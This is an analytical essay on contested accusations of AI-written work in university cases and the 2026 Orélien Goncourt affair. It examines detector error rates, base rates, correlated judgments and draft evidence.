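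Oelze relied on Turnitin, which gave the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby's parents ran it through Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT, and both gave a 0% chance that AI wrote it. Oelze reported that Newby denied fabricating the essay with AI but admitted using Grammarly, a program that corrects grammar and can also generate text. According to Newby's lawsuit, he denied using Grammarly to write the essay. Both accounts can be true if he used Grammarly only for corrections.

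The university also held the essay's style against him because it thought the style "too advanced" for a first-year student, according to Newsday. Newby attributed the style to his disabilities and his tutoring.

On December 3 Michael Lacombe, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, told Newby that Oelze had found him responsible and that he had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to reach its own decision, but that the system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He advised Newby to remind Lacombe that he disagreed and had not written his essay with AI. Newby asked for an appeal, but Lacombe refused on December 7, writing that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

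The penalty was small, but CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a second offense could have led to expulsion. Newby sued in July 2025. Adelphi argued that it had rational evidence and that only its Code of Academic Integrity applied, not the Code of Conduct that gave students the rights Newby claimed.

Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled for Newby on January 28, 2026, and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. She gave four reasons:

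- Oelze's email undermined his own accusation, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason".
- Adelphi hadn't let Newby consult an advisor of his choice, although the Code of Conduct promised one and did not exclude plagiarism cases.
- Lacombe hadn't considered the two detector results in Newby's favor.
- Lacombe had decided both the case and the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

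The email is the least convincing of the four reasons. Newby's lawyers called it a "disavowal", but Oelze may only have been telling Newby how to restate his own position. The other three concern procedure and would hold whatever Oelze believed.

Marber did not decide whether Newby used AI, although CBS News reported that the court had found that Newby did not. She wrote that a court reviewing a private school's discipline may only decide whether the school acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules, so the result would have been the same if other evidence had shown that a chatbot wrote the essay. The Minnesota courts also did not decide who wrote Yang's answers, but in that case the university's own finding still stands.

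### Three detectors and no arithmetic

Marber faulted Lacombe for ignoring the two results of 0%, but she didn't say how much they should have counted. Two such results don't necessarily outweigh one flag from a more accurate detector. Suppose that Turnitin catches 85% of machine-generated essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, so that its flag has a likelihood ratio of 85 in favor of machine authorship. If each of the other two detectors catches only 50% of machine-generated essays and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, a "human" verdict from one has a ratio of 50/90, or 0.56. If their verdicts are independent, the two ratios multiply to 0.31, and the combined evidence still favors machine authorship by about 26 to 1.

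If the other two detectors each catch 95% of AI text and wrongly flag 2% of human text, each "human" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 5/98. The combined ratio is about 0.22, which favors Newby. The answer therefore depends on how each detector performs on essays by first-year students with tutors, and neither side seems to have had those figures.

### The standard of proof and who had to meet it

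Both universities' rules required a finding to be more likely true than not, a standard lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The table compares the cases on points that could lead two examiners to different verdicts.

| | Minnesota | Adelphi |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | Answers in an exam, chiefly one question worth 6.6% | A whole essay |
| Comparison material | ChatGPT's answers, two samples of Yang's writing, course reading | Texts that trained the detectors; expectations of a first-year student |
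| Base rate | Not stated | Not stated |
| Standard of proof at the university | More likely than not | More likely than not, under the code that Marber applied |
| Who had to prove the case at the university | The university, at a hearing | In practice Newby, because the finding stood unless he contested it |
| Who had to persuade the court | Yang | Newby |

The evidence needed to show that a student "more likely than not" used AI depends on the base rate of AI use. An examiner who thinks that 5% of students use AI needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to pass 50%. With a base rate of 20%, a ratio above 4 is enough, and with a base rate of 50%, any evidence that favors machine authorship is enough. If the university required 90% certainty, the required ratios would rise to 171, 36 and 9.

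The base rate is hard to estimate for a single student. The University of Minnesota held 188 students responsible for dishonest use of AI in 2023–24, about half of all its confirmed cases of dishonesty, but that number leaves out students who were never caught. The homework incident raises the starting odds for Yang, and Dowd's description of him lowers them. Huckfeldt's remark about coincidence concerns only how often such matches would occur if Yang had not used ChatGPT, which is half of the likelihood ratio and separate from the starting odds.

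The other graders could have estimated how often students who don't use ChatGPT match it this closely by comparing the answers of Yang's fellow students with ChatGPT's in the same way, though the accounts of the case mention no such comparison. Suppose 60% of students who use ChatGPT produce matches this close. If 3% of the others do too, a match is 20 times as likely from a student who used ChatGPT, and a base rate of 10% rises to 69%. If 20% of the others do, because everyone learned the same standard examples from the same books, a match is 3 times as likely and the base rate rises to 25%. Matching sentences should be much rarer among honest students than matching ideas, so the exact matches were probably the university's best evidence.

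The number of ChatGPT answers the graders generated also matters, because ChatGPT words its reply differently each time. A professor who tries ten times and keeps the closest reply will find a better match than one who tries once. A fair test would fix the number of attempts in advance, keep every reply, and let the accused student's side run it too.

Singling out one answer from many creates a similar problem. If a student writes 15 answers alone and a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written answers, there is a 54% chance that it flags at least one, assuming independent errors. Krietzman's point about the other questions is therefore relevant, but it doesn't clear Yang, because a student could easily use ChatGPT for just one answer.

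By the rule given earlier, acting at 50% makes sense only if a false accusation is exactly as bad as missing a machine-generated text. That threshold seems strict on students when the penalty is expulsion and the loss of a visa, but quite reasonable when it is a workshop. The vice provost in Yang's case would probably reply that missing a dishonest researcher also does serious harm, since he argued that one finding of dishonesty casts doubt on all of a researcher's work. Universities could still require more evidence for heavier penalties.

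### When four examiners agree

The Cheat Sheet's author considered the graders' unanimity decisive because four subject experts were unlikely to all be wrong. That argument would be strong if each had reached the same conclusion after reading the exam separately. But the graders shared a PDF of ChatGPT's answer, and the published accounts don't show how much each suspected before hearing from the others.

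When a colleague sends a professor an exam with the comment that it looks like ChatGPT, an unfamiliar acronym that might have seemed a sign of wide reading looks suspicious. The professor also has a reason to start from a higher probability that the student used AI, because a respected colleague is worried. This is sensible for one reader, but the colleague's suspicion then affects both verdicts, so a panel that adds them together counts it twice. Bassler worried about the same double counting when Fitzgerald used evidence that the jury had already heard.

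Suppose four examiners each flag 80% of machine-generated exams and 20% of human-written ones. A "machine" verdict from one examiner is then four times as likely for a machine-generated exam as for a human-written one, a likelihood ratio of 4. The table shows how strong the evidence is when all four say "machine", if the later three judge independently, adopt the first examiner's verdict half the time, or always adopt it.

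| The other three examiners | All four say "machine" about a machine text | All four say "machine" about a human text | Likelihood ratio | Probability from a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 41% | 0.16% | 256 | 93% |
| Follow the first half the time | 58% | 4.3% | 13.5 | 42% |
| Always follow the first | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |

In the middle row, the student is still more likely innocent than guilty, even though four experts agree that the student used AI. Someone who sees only the four signatures can't tell which row applies.

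Later decisions added less evidence about who wrote the exam than the number of people involved suggests. The five panel members trusted the graders' ability to recognize machine text, the vice provost reviewed the panel's decision, and the Court of Appeals asked whether the evidence supported it. The panel heard Yang in person, and several of these people could have noticed a serious error, but they didn't form ten independent opinions. At Adelphi, the faculty group reviewed Oelze's evidence, so its judgment wasn't independent either.

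Examiners can avoid most of this by writing down a verdict, a confidence rating and their reasons before they talk to one another, as the five frequent chatbot users did. Once a grader has discussed a case, their judgment is no longer independent, so a university would need to bring in a colleague who hasn't heard about it.

The Minnesota panel said that it didn't rely on the GPTZero score, but its members had seen the figure of 89%, and people find it hard to ignore a number once they know it. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, by the law firm Steptoe, contrasts Adelphi's reliance on a detector with the Minnesota professors' reliance on style and course content. That contrast is a little too neat, because the score may have influenced the Minnesota panel too. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to discuss with the student, which would help in both cases.

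### Setting the false positive rate in advance

Neither university said beforehand how many honest students it was willing to accuse. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution decide this first. The institution sets a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, such as 0.5% or 1%. It then calibrates each detector to that rate on texts known to be written by humans, as Ozaman did for Kazakh, and picks the one that catches the most machine text. The cap is an error rate, so it means the same thing for every detector, whereas a detector's score does not.

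Jabarian and Imas tested the idea on 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set of the same size. For each of the 24 combinations of genre and model, they calculated how often a detector scores a random machine passage above a random human one.

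| Detector | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.8% | 100% |
| OriginalityAI | 98.4% | 100% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 100% |
| RoBERTa (free, trained on GPT-2 text) | 39.6% | 78.5% |

Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap on false positives without missing much more machine text. RoBERTa became useless under a strict cap. Pangram also did well on passages under 50 words and on text from StealthGPT, a program that disguises machine writing, while OriginalityAI and GPTZero did poorly on both. For each machine passage it caught, Pangram cost about half as much as OriginalityAI and almost a third as much as GPTZero.

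These results are weak evidence in either court case. The human passages include no student essays or exam answers, and the older novels especially differ from machine text in ways that a 2024 exam would not. Each passage came entirely from a person or entirely from a model, but Pangram made many more errors on sentences that people had written with a model's help. Jabarian and Imas picked some of the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors, which makes the detectors look slightly better than they are.

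Some genres also have too few human-written texts to test a strict cap on the rate of false flags. A single false flag among the 192 résumé passages would be a rate of 0.52%, which is over a cap of 0.5%. A university would need about 600 pieces of student work without a false flag to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

Even when a detector's false positive rate is capped at a low level, its flags can still be wrong fairly often. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written essays and catches 95% of machine-generated ones, about a third of its flags are wrong when only 1% of essays are machine-generated. At that false positive rate, an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.025% per essay.

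Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap in education partly because it makes a detector less likely to flag essays that students have only corrected with a tool such as Grammarly, though the detector then misses more machine text. Such a cap might have mattered more for Newby than the choice of detector. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors, models and programs that disguise machine text to keep changing, so they want regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

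### Applying a cap to human examiners

The same procedure could work for professors. A department would collect exam answers that students wrote under supervision, mix them with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, and have each examiner judge them alone. It would then choose a voting rule that keeps false accusations under the cap. With the four invented examiners above, requiring three to agree would accuse 2.7% of honest students and catch 82% of machine-generated exams. Under a cap of 1%, all four would have to agree, which would accuse 0.16% of honest students and catch 41% of machine-generated exams. If the examiners half follow one another, even a unanimous vote would accuse 4.3% of honest students, which is over the cap.

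People are harder to calibrate than software. A small doctoral program might have 30 usable answers, far too few to test a cap of 1%. Examiners' thresholds can also shift, as one frequent chatbot user's did, so the department would have to repeat the test as new models appear.

A test without names would also prevent the Minnesota graders from using their knowledge of how Yang writes, which they said they relied on. The department could test that kind of knowledge separately by giving examiners several anonymous exam answers and earlier writing by the same students, and asking them to match the two. If professors often fail to match honest students' exams to their earlier writing, then "not in his voice" is poor evidence that a chatbot wrote an exam.

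## The Orélien novel and the Prix Goncourt

The universities that accused Yang and Newby had codes that set how much evidence a finding needed. The jury of the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, had no agreed rules when an X account accused a novel on its list in September 2026. The jury removed the book within four days. The author, Thélyson Orélien, denies that a language model wrote any of *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"). Nobody has proved that one did or established how he wrote the book.

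### From the Fnac prize to the break with Boréal

Orélien was born in Haiti in 1988 and settled in Quebec after the 2010 earthquake, according to *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the Goncourt* (Joseph, 2026). His first novel follows a Haitian refugee who seeks asylum in Canada. Boréal published it in Montreal in March 2026, and Grasset in Paris in August. On September 2 the Académie Goncourt named it among sixteen candidates.

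On September 21 the French retail chain Fnac gave the book its prize for best novel. The same day an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "report your Claude", after the chatbot) announced that AI had written almost all of it. Samuel Fitoussi, an essayist and columnist for Le Figaro, later admitted to being one of several people behind the account, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). He said neither Orélien's politics nor the novel's subject had motivated them.

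According to Kahl's *The Author Who Never Used AI* (2026), Orélien said he began the novel in Laval, near Montreal, in autumn 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. He denied that any sentence had come from a machine, but acknowledged occasionally using tools for research, such as looking up idioms in other languages. On September 23, both of his publishers still supported him, according to 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026).

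Philippe Claudel, the novelist who presides over the Académie Goncourt, at first urged great caution and said he always gave the benefit of the doubt, as franceinfo's *L'écrivain Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir utilisé une IA* reported. On September 25 the academy removed the novel. It called the book "in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence" and cited converging analyses by researchers and journalists. It also cited plagiarism. Radio-Canada had found that an older, prizewinning text by Orélien repeated sentences from a 1960 book almost word for word. He admitted that a column and a short story of his contained plagiarism, and apologized.

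The plagiarism concerns earlier texts, and copying a sentence years ago is no sign that a chatbot wrote a novel. It does make the author's denial less credible, but that denial was already weak evidence, because a writer who had used AI would also have had reason to deny it.

RTL's *Un roman écrit avec l'IA ?* (2026) described the removal as prudence, meant to protect the prize's reputation. A few days earlier, caution had worked in Orélien's favor. Under the rule given earlier, a jury that thinks wrongly removing a novel is as bad as giving the prize to a machine-written one should remove a novel once the probability that it is machine-written passes 50%. A jury that worries more about the author should require a higher probability. Claudel may have changed his mind about the evidence or about which mistake he feared more, and a press statement doesn't show which.

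In mid-October, the Prix Médicis dropped the novel too. Orélien wrote that the threats and racist harassment had become unbearable, and soon gave up trying to document his drafts. Boréal broke with him on October 21, after gathering the working versions of the manuscript and commissioning an outside analysis, which found "traces of AI tags in the metadata" (quoted in Nacer, 2026, *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*). Metadata is information that software stores in a file about that file. Two days later, Claudel told RTL (*Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, 2026) that everything had pointed to the same conclusion, whichever detector was used. Orélien still denies the accusation. Fnac has said that it will re-examine its prize without prejudging the result.

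### The twentieth power

The X account had put more than twenty passages through Pangram, including the first two chapters, and reported "100% AI" for nearly all of them. To show how unlikely a mistake was, it took the 0.0041% false positive rate that Pangram advertises and multiplied it by itself twenty times:

0.000041²⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁸⁸

That is a probability of one in an 88-digit number. Casaux (2026) criticized the calculation in detail the next day in *IA ou pas ?*, although he dislikes AI and thought the suspicion was worth pursuing.

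Multiplying is correct only if the twenty passages are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. These passages come from one book by one author. If something about Orélien's prose causes Pangram to misjudge a passage in the first chapter, it will probably cause the same mistake in the tenth.

The size of the error depends on how many false flags come from authors like that. Suppose that 99% of Pangram's false positives are chance errors on single passages, and 1% come from writers whose style always triggers a false positive. The chance that it flags twenty passages of a human-written book is then about 1% of 0.0041%, or one in 2.4 million, which is more than 10⁸⁰ times the accuser's figure. If all false positives came from such writers, twenty flags would be as likely as one, with a chance of about one in 24,000.

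The other mistake would remain even if the passages were independent. Pangram's rate is the probability of a flag given a human author. The accuser used it as if it were the probability of a human author given a flag. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, and a small example shows the difference. Suppose a publishing season has 500 novels, a model wrote 5 of them, and a detector catches all 5 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 495, which is about 5 more:

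probability of a flag, given a human author: 5 / 495 ≈ 1%

probability of a human author, given a flag: 5 / (5 + 5) = 50%

At the advertised false positive rate, the expected number of false flags that season is 0.02, and about 0.4% of flagged novels would have human authors. That would be strong evidence against any flagged author, but 0.4% is a hundred times the rate the accuser started from. The 0.4% figure also depends on the share of novels that are machine generated, which nobody knows.

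Casaux also objected that a person can make any book look bad by testing many fragments and publishing the ones that trigger the detector. Later tests covered the whole novel, which answers the objection about choosing passages. The Montreal newspaper La Presse ran the full text through Pangram and got 94%. *Roman de la rentrée 2026 et IA* (2026), by Lucide, a French company that sells a competing detector, reports that all 34 chapters and the epilogue were classified as generated, with 34 of the 35 scoring 100% and one scoring 96.7%.

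Testing many novels also raises the chance of a false accusation. The account said it had found two other authors who used AI, so it had evidently tested more than one novel. In the hypothetical season of 500 novels, a group that tested them all at a false positive rate of 1% would almost certainly flag at least one innocent author.

### Which writers should he be compared with?

The advertised 0.0041% comes from about a million English web documents. Orélien writes literary French, grew up in Haiti and has lived in Quebec since his early twenties. The table lists the results that people have cited for and against him on text that humans wrote, or presumably wrote.

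| Writing tested | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million English web documents | Pangram 4 | 0.0041% called AI |
| French web documents | Pangram 4 | About 0.0026% called AI |
| 24,586 texts by learners of English | Pangram 4 | 1 called AI |
| 20 texts by Orélien, 2010–2017 | Pangram | 14 human, 6 mixed, 0 AI |
| A 2006 novel by Bryan Perro of Quebec | Apparently Pangram | 73% AI |
| 3 columns by Orélien, 2013–2014 | Lucide 3.0 | 0% AI |
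| 10 recent French bestsellers | Lucide 3.0 | No chapter called AI |
| 7 novels by Haitian and African authors | Lucide 3.0 | No chapter called AI |

François Negroni, who defended Orélien on X, argued that the detector was picking up an accent, a French shaped by Creole and exile. He relied on the experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native writers of English. Casaux replied that those essays were flagged for a limited, predictable vocabulary, a complaint that hardly applies to a literary novelist, and that Pangram 4 had no false positives on the same essays, according to the company's own figures.

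The best test of the accent theory is Orélien's own writing from before ChatGPT. Casaux found 20 such texts, and Pangram labeled none of them AI. He concluded that the "migrant" style can't be what Pangram detected in the novel, unless Orélien learned it very recently. This seems right, but Pangram labeled 6 of the 20 texts "mixed", meaning partly machine-written, which is impossible for a text from 2010 or 2017. If "mixed" counts as a false positive, the rate for this author is 30%, about 7,000 times the advertised rate. Otherwise it is 0 of 20, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

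These older texts are also an imperfect sample of how he writes fiction. Lucide's columns are journalism, and the company says it found no literary text of his from before 2022. Some of his early work contains other people's sentences, so a stylistic comparison may partly reflect the style of the authors he copied.

Perro's result comes from only one novel, so, as Kahl rightly says, it can't show how often the tool errs. Perhaps many novelists tested their old books and only the surprising score made the news. Still, a score of 73% for a book from 2006 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool scores published fiction from Quebec much as it scores web pages.

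Lucide's comparison is the most careful in the affair, and it addresses the accent theory directly. The company bought 17 books, including seven Haitian and African novels, six of them published before 2022. It ran all 706 chapters, almost 1.3 million words, through its detector, which flagged none. But the objection to the twentieth power applies here too, this time in Orélien's favor, because a detector that errs on an author's style would err throughout the book. If the chapters were independent, the result would rule out false positive rates above about 0.4%. Counted by book, it rules out only rates above 16%, or above 35% for the seven Haitian and African novels.

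If Lucide's software catches nearly every machine-written novel, a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of at least 6 by the first comparison, or at least 3 by the second. The true ratio may be far higher, but showing that would require testing more books, and Lucide has a financial interest in a higher figure because it sells the detector.

Older classics are a poor reference group for Orélien's novel. Victor Hugo's writing failed a detection test that a LinkedIn user published, while Pangram rated Maupassant and Baudelaire 100% human, according to Loupia (2026) in *IA & littérature*. Language models have been trained on famous books, and their training texts are unusually predictable to them. This can mislead the many detectors that score predictability, as the University of Pennsylvania computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does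 that actually mean?* (2026). When the science blogger Janelle Shane tested a passage from her 2019 book in late 2022, one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it. Pangram instead learns from examples of human and machine text, and a novel from 2026 is too new to be in most models' training data. Hugo's failure is therefore weak evidence in Orélien's favor.

The closest thing to a fair comparison with his rivals came on October 6. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that all eight novels on the academy's second list were checked with Pangram 4. This was sensible for a jury that wanted to avoid a second scandal, but it shows little about Pangram's reliability, since even eight clean results would be compatible with a false positive rate of 31%.

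A proper reference corpus would contain literary novels written before ChatGPT by writers from Haiti and Quebec. A tester would need about 300 of them with no false positives to show that the false positive rate is below 1%. There may not be 300 suitable first novels by Haitian writers in Quebec, so the tester would have to widen the group and argue that the added books are similar enough. People who cite 0.0041% in effect treat every English web page as part of that group.

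### What readers noticed in the prose

Some people suspected the novel without software. Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, said that repeated turns of phrase, a three-part rhythm and a very uniform style made her suspect AI before she used a detector. The five frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' experiment also looked for lists of three. But the three-part rhythm is a classical device that schoolchildren learn to identify in French, so it probably occurs more often in French literary prose written by humans than in American news. Uniformity is the better clue, because only a reader of the whole book can notice it. Bory's judgment was independent of the detector, but it is harder to say whether it was also independent of the accusation, which drew about 2.5 million views on X.

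Casaux thought the difference between the novel and Orélien's older texts was obvious to anyone who can still read. Most reviewers had enjoyed the same pages. Mouliès (2026), in *Regarder la critique*, counts literary critics among the first victims of the affair, and perhaps among the culprits, since their enthusiasm had made the book famous. Critics could praise the novel without judging that a person wrote it, but a critic who never considered a machine as the author was in effect assuming that the base rate of machine-written novels was near zero. After September 21, nobody could read the book with that assumption.

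Experiments on fiction give little reason to trust either group. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes a study in which Suvanto and colleagues cut twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. They showed 119 people pairs of excerpts and gave them 90 seconds to pick the machine's version. The participants chose correctly in 297 of 595 pairs, or 49.9%. Simple software that counted single words was right 93% to 98% of the time.

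The software found that the model varied its vocabulary more than the novelists did, using "remarked" or "responded" where Christie wrote "said". The software succeeded partly because the novels are old and full of words that GPT-4.1 would not use, so the gap would probably be smaller for a novel from 2026. The readers also had only a paragraph to judge, whereas Bory and the reviewers had a whole book.

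A reader can also suspect that a text is machine generated while completely distrusting the evidence for it. In May 2026 Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, posted a 100% score from the AI detector Pangram for the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). One commentator, jamescosullivan, in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, called AI detectors useless but said he believed the accusation anyway. This is consistent if he relies on his own reading, but then his record as a reader needs to be tested.

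### When every detector agrees

Claudel's remark that all the detectors converged conflicts with early reports. On September 23, 24matins wrote that detectors clearly contradicted one another about the novel, and Kahl also reports different verdicts on the same pages. Claudel may have meant only the analyses the academy consulted. The choice of detectors matters, since a free tool trained on GPT-2 can disagree with Pangram on many texts.

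Legouge (2026), in *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, tested Pangram and GPTZero in early October and found that both usually recognized fully generated text but disagreed about text that a person and a model had worked on together. If good detectors disagreed about the novel, it would therefore be less likely that a model produced all of it from simple prompts, and more likely that the text is a mixture or that one detector is wrong. Lucide's detector has a separate label for human text that a model has retouched, and gave it to none of the 35 chapters.

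A 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI allows a better estimate of how strong agreement is as evidence. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the group collected 495 passages that 99 authors had written before ChatGPT, a third of them fiction and the rest blog posts and scientific writing. The group also had three language models write passages, first from simple prompts and then from prompts that included five real passages by the author they were to imitate.

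| Detector | Human passages flagged | Imitations missed, all genres | Imitations missed, scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (3.8%) | 18% | 29% |

Each of the three missed at most 0.7% of the text from simple prompts. In fiction, they missed only 1% to 5% of the imitations, so they would probably still catch a novelist who gives a model samples of his own prose.

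The detectors work in different ways, but all three did worst on imitated scientific writing. When several of them classify a scientific paper as human, the second and third results therefore add less evidence than they seem to. Their false alarms overlapped much less. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged. Agreement that a text is machine generated is thus better evidence than agreement that it is human. This makes Claudel's argument stronger than his critics allow, if the detectors he had in mind were good.

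The test's sample was small, which is a recurring problem in this affair. Its fiction came from about 33 authors, so even a detector that flagged none of it could wrongly flag the work of almost 9% of novelists. Epoch AI also tested an earlier version of Pangram than the one used to check the academy's second list.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, had earlier tested detectors on human prose and found that Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognized it as human. In May the Guild nevertheless said that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts". The two statements are compatible because publishers screen so many manuscripts that even a low false positive rate harms some authors. According to the Guild, an author can lose a contract and a reputation over a false positive.

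Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which receives many machine-written stories, told NPR that editors should reject suspect submissions without accusing the author. Editors can do this because rejections are private. The Académie Goncourt had already published its list, so it could not drop the novel quietly. It could have cited only the plagiarism, or said that doubts remained, but it chose to state that a machine had very probably written most of the book.

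### Suspicion and race

Orélien said that the accusers wanted to attack his voice and silence him. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, argues that institutions shifted the blame to one author to protect their authority, and that people are too quick to suspect Black intelligence of being a fraud. Bock (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA*, describes how journalists retested Orélien's prose and dug up old plagiarism. Beaufils (2026), in *Du nom que l'on donne aux "affaires"*, thinks the largest outlets published their analyses much too fast. Claudel warned publicly that a Black author of Haitian origin was vulnerable in the French political climate.

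Kahl separates what happened to Orélien, some of which was plainly racist, from the question of whether Pangram treats writers unequally. Nobody has shown that it does for Haitian French. He also says he can't tell whether a white writer would have fared better, because there is no clean comparison.

Race can matter in a third way, even if the detector is unbiased and the accusers are honest, when readers test some authors' books more often than others'. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of novels, whoever wrote them. If readers test 50% of the successful novels by Black immigrants and 5% of those by everyone else, an innocent author in the first group is ten times as likely to face a false accusation. A study of the detector would find no bias. Checking for this effect would require knowing which books people tested and why, including the ones that passed, but the accusers have published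 only the results for books that were flagged. Even the full results would not show whether a particular accusation is true.

### Jerry Falade and a different criterion

Two months earlier, an American publishing deal had collapsed over what the author had told his agency about AI. Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, had sold a crime novel as part of a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million, after fourteen publishers bid for it. On July 29 his literary agency, Europa Content, withdrew the manuscript. His agent, Marc Gerald, said the agency had questioned Falade about AI before the sale and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. These details come from SmarterArticles, a blog sympathetic to Falade.

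Nobody at the agency said that a machine had written the book. The agency hadn't run a detector, because it had found Falade's explanation credible at the time. Some trade publications reportedly used the detector Pangram, and Falade says that a journalist submitted the manuscript to a detector without his consent and received a report listing 46 em dashes and 18 sentences of the form "not X, but Y".

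Falade denies that AI wrote the novel. He says he ran a language model on his own computer for research, including on the chemistry of disposing of a body. He also objected to what he called a "troubling assumption" that a Black writer's successful work could not be his own.

The Académie Goncourt and Europa Content therefore made different claims. The academy said the novel was probably machine-generated, a claim about the text that can be false. Europa said it could no longer vouch for how the book came about, which can be true even if a person wrote every word. Europa's criterion puts the burden of proof on the author, so an innocent writer with no records fails it despite passing the academy's.

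A publisher has a reason to use the stricter standard, because American copyright doesn't protect material that a machine generated without enough human authorship. A company that pays millions for exclusive rights needs to know that those rights exist. A prize jury buys no rights, so who worded the book matters more to it. Readers seldom notice this difference, and a withdrawal made because nobody can verify the author's account looks to them the same as a finding that he cheated.

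### What drafts and files can show

Falade said that he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book's development. Such records are potentially much stronger evidence than style, because they concern how this particular text was written and require no comparison with a reference population. Their value depends on how easily someone could fake them. In Ceglia's case, somebody had backdated the Word documents containing the emails. A model can also produce a rough early version of a finished chapter in seconds. Messages on a friend's phone, or a version history kept by a cloud company, are harder to invent afterwards.

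Missing drafts are weaker evidence that a novelist used AI than convincing drafts are that he didn't. Suppose that 60% of novelists who write without AI could produce convincing dated drafts, and that 15% of those who had a model write the book could too. Novelists who wrote without AI are then four times as likely to be able to produce such drafts, and those who had a model write the book are about twice as likely (85/40) to be unable to. Orélien's decision to stop documenting his drafts therefore counts against him, but not by much, and he had other reasons to stop talking because he was receiving threats.

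Boréal's discovery is better evidence than a detector's score because it doesn't depend on style. But as Legouge (2026) points out in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, it doesn't show what the AI did. A tag in a file is much more likely if a writer used AI than if he never touched it, but it distinguishes poorly between a writer who pasted in whole chapters and one who pasted in an answer about a foreign idiom, a use Orélien has admitted. Fabris (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* ("Thélyson Orélien used AI to write his novel"), reported the finding and attributed the headline's claim to the publisher. Boréal said that it didn't know how far Orélien had used AI and probably never would. It justified the break as a matter of trust, so its criterion was closer to Europa's than to the academy's.

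The most useful document would be the draft that Orélien says he finished in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. The manuscript reached Boréal in September 2025. If a reliably dated copy of the draft turned up and most of its sentences matched the published ones, the accusation would fail, whatever Pangram's score. If the draft told the same story in different sentences, it would still be unclear whether Orélien revised it himself over the next six years, as authors do, or a model rewrote it. If a model rewrote it, readers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether he wrote the novel, because some care who thought of the story and others care who chose the words.
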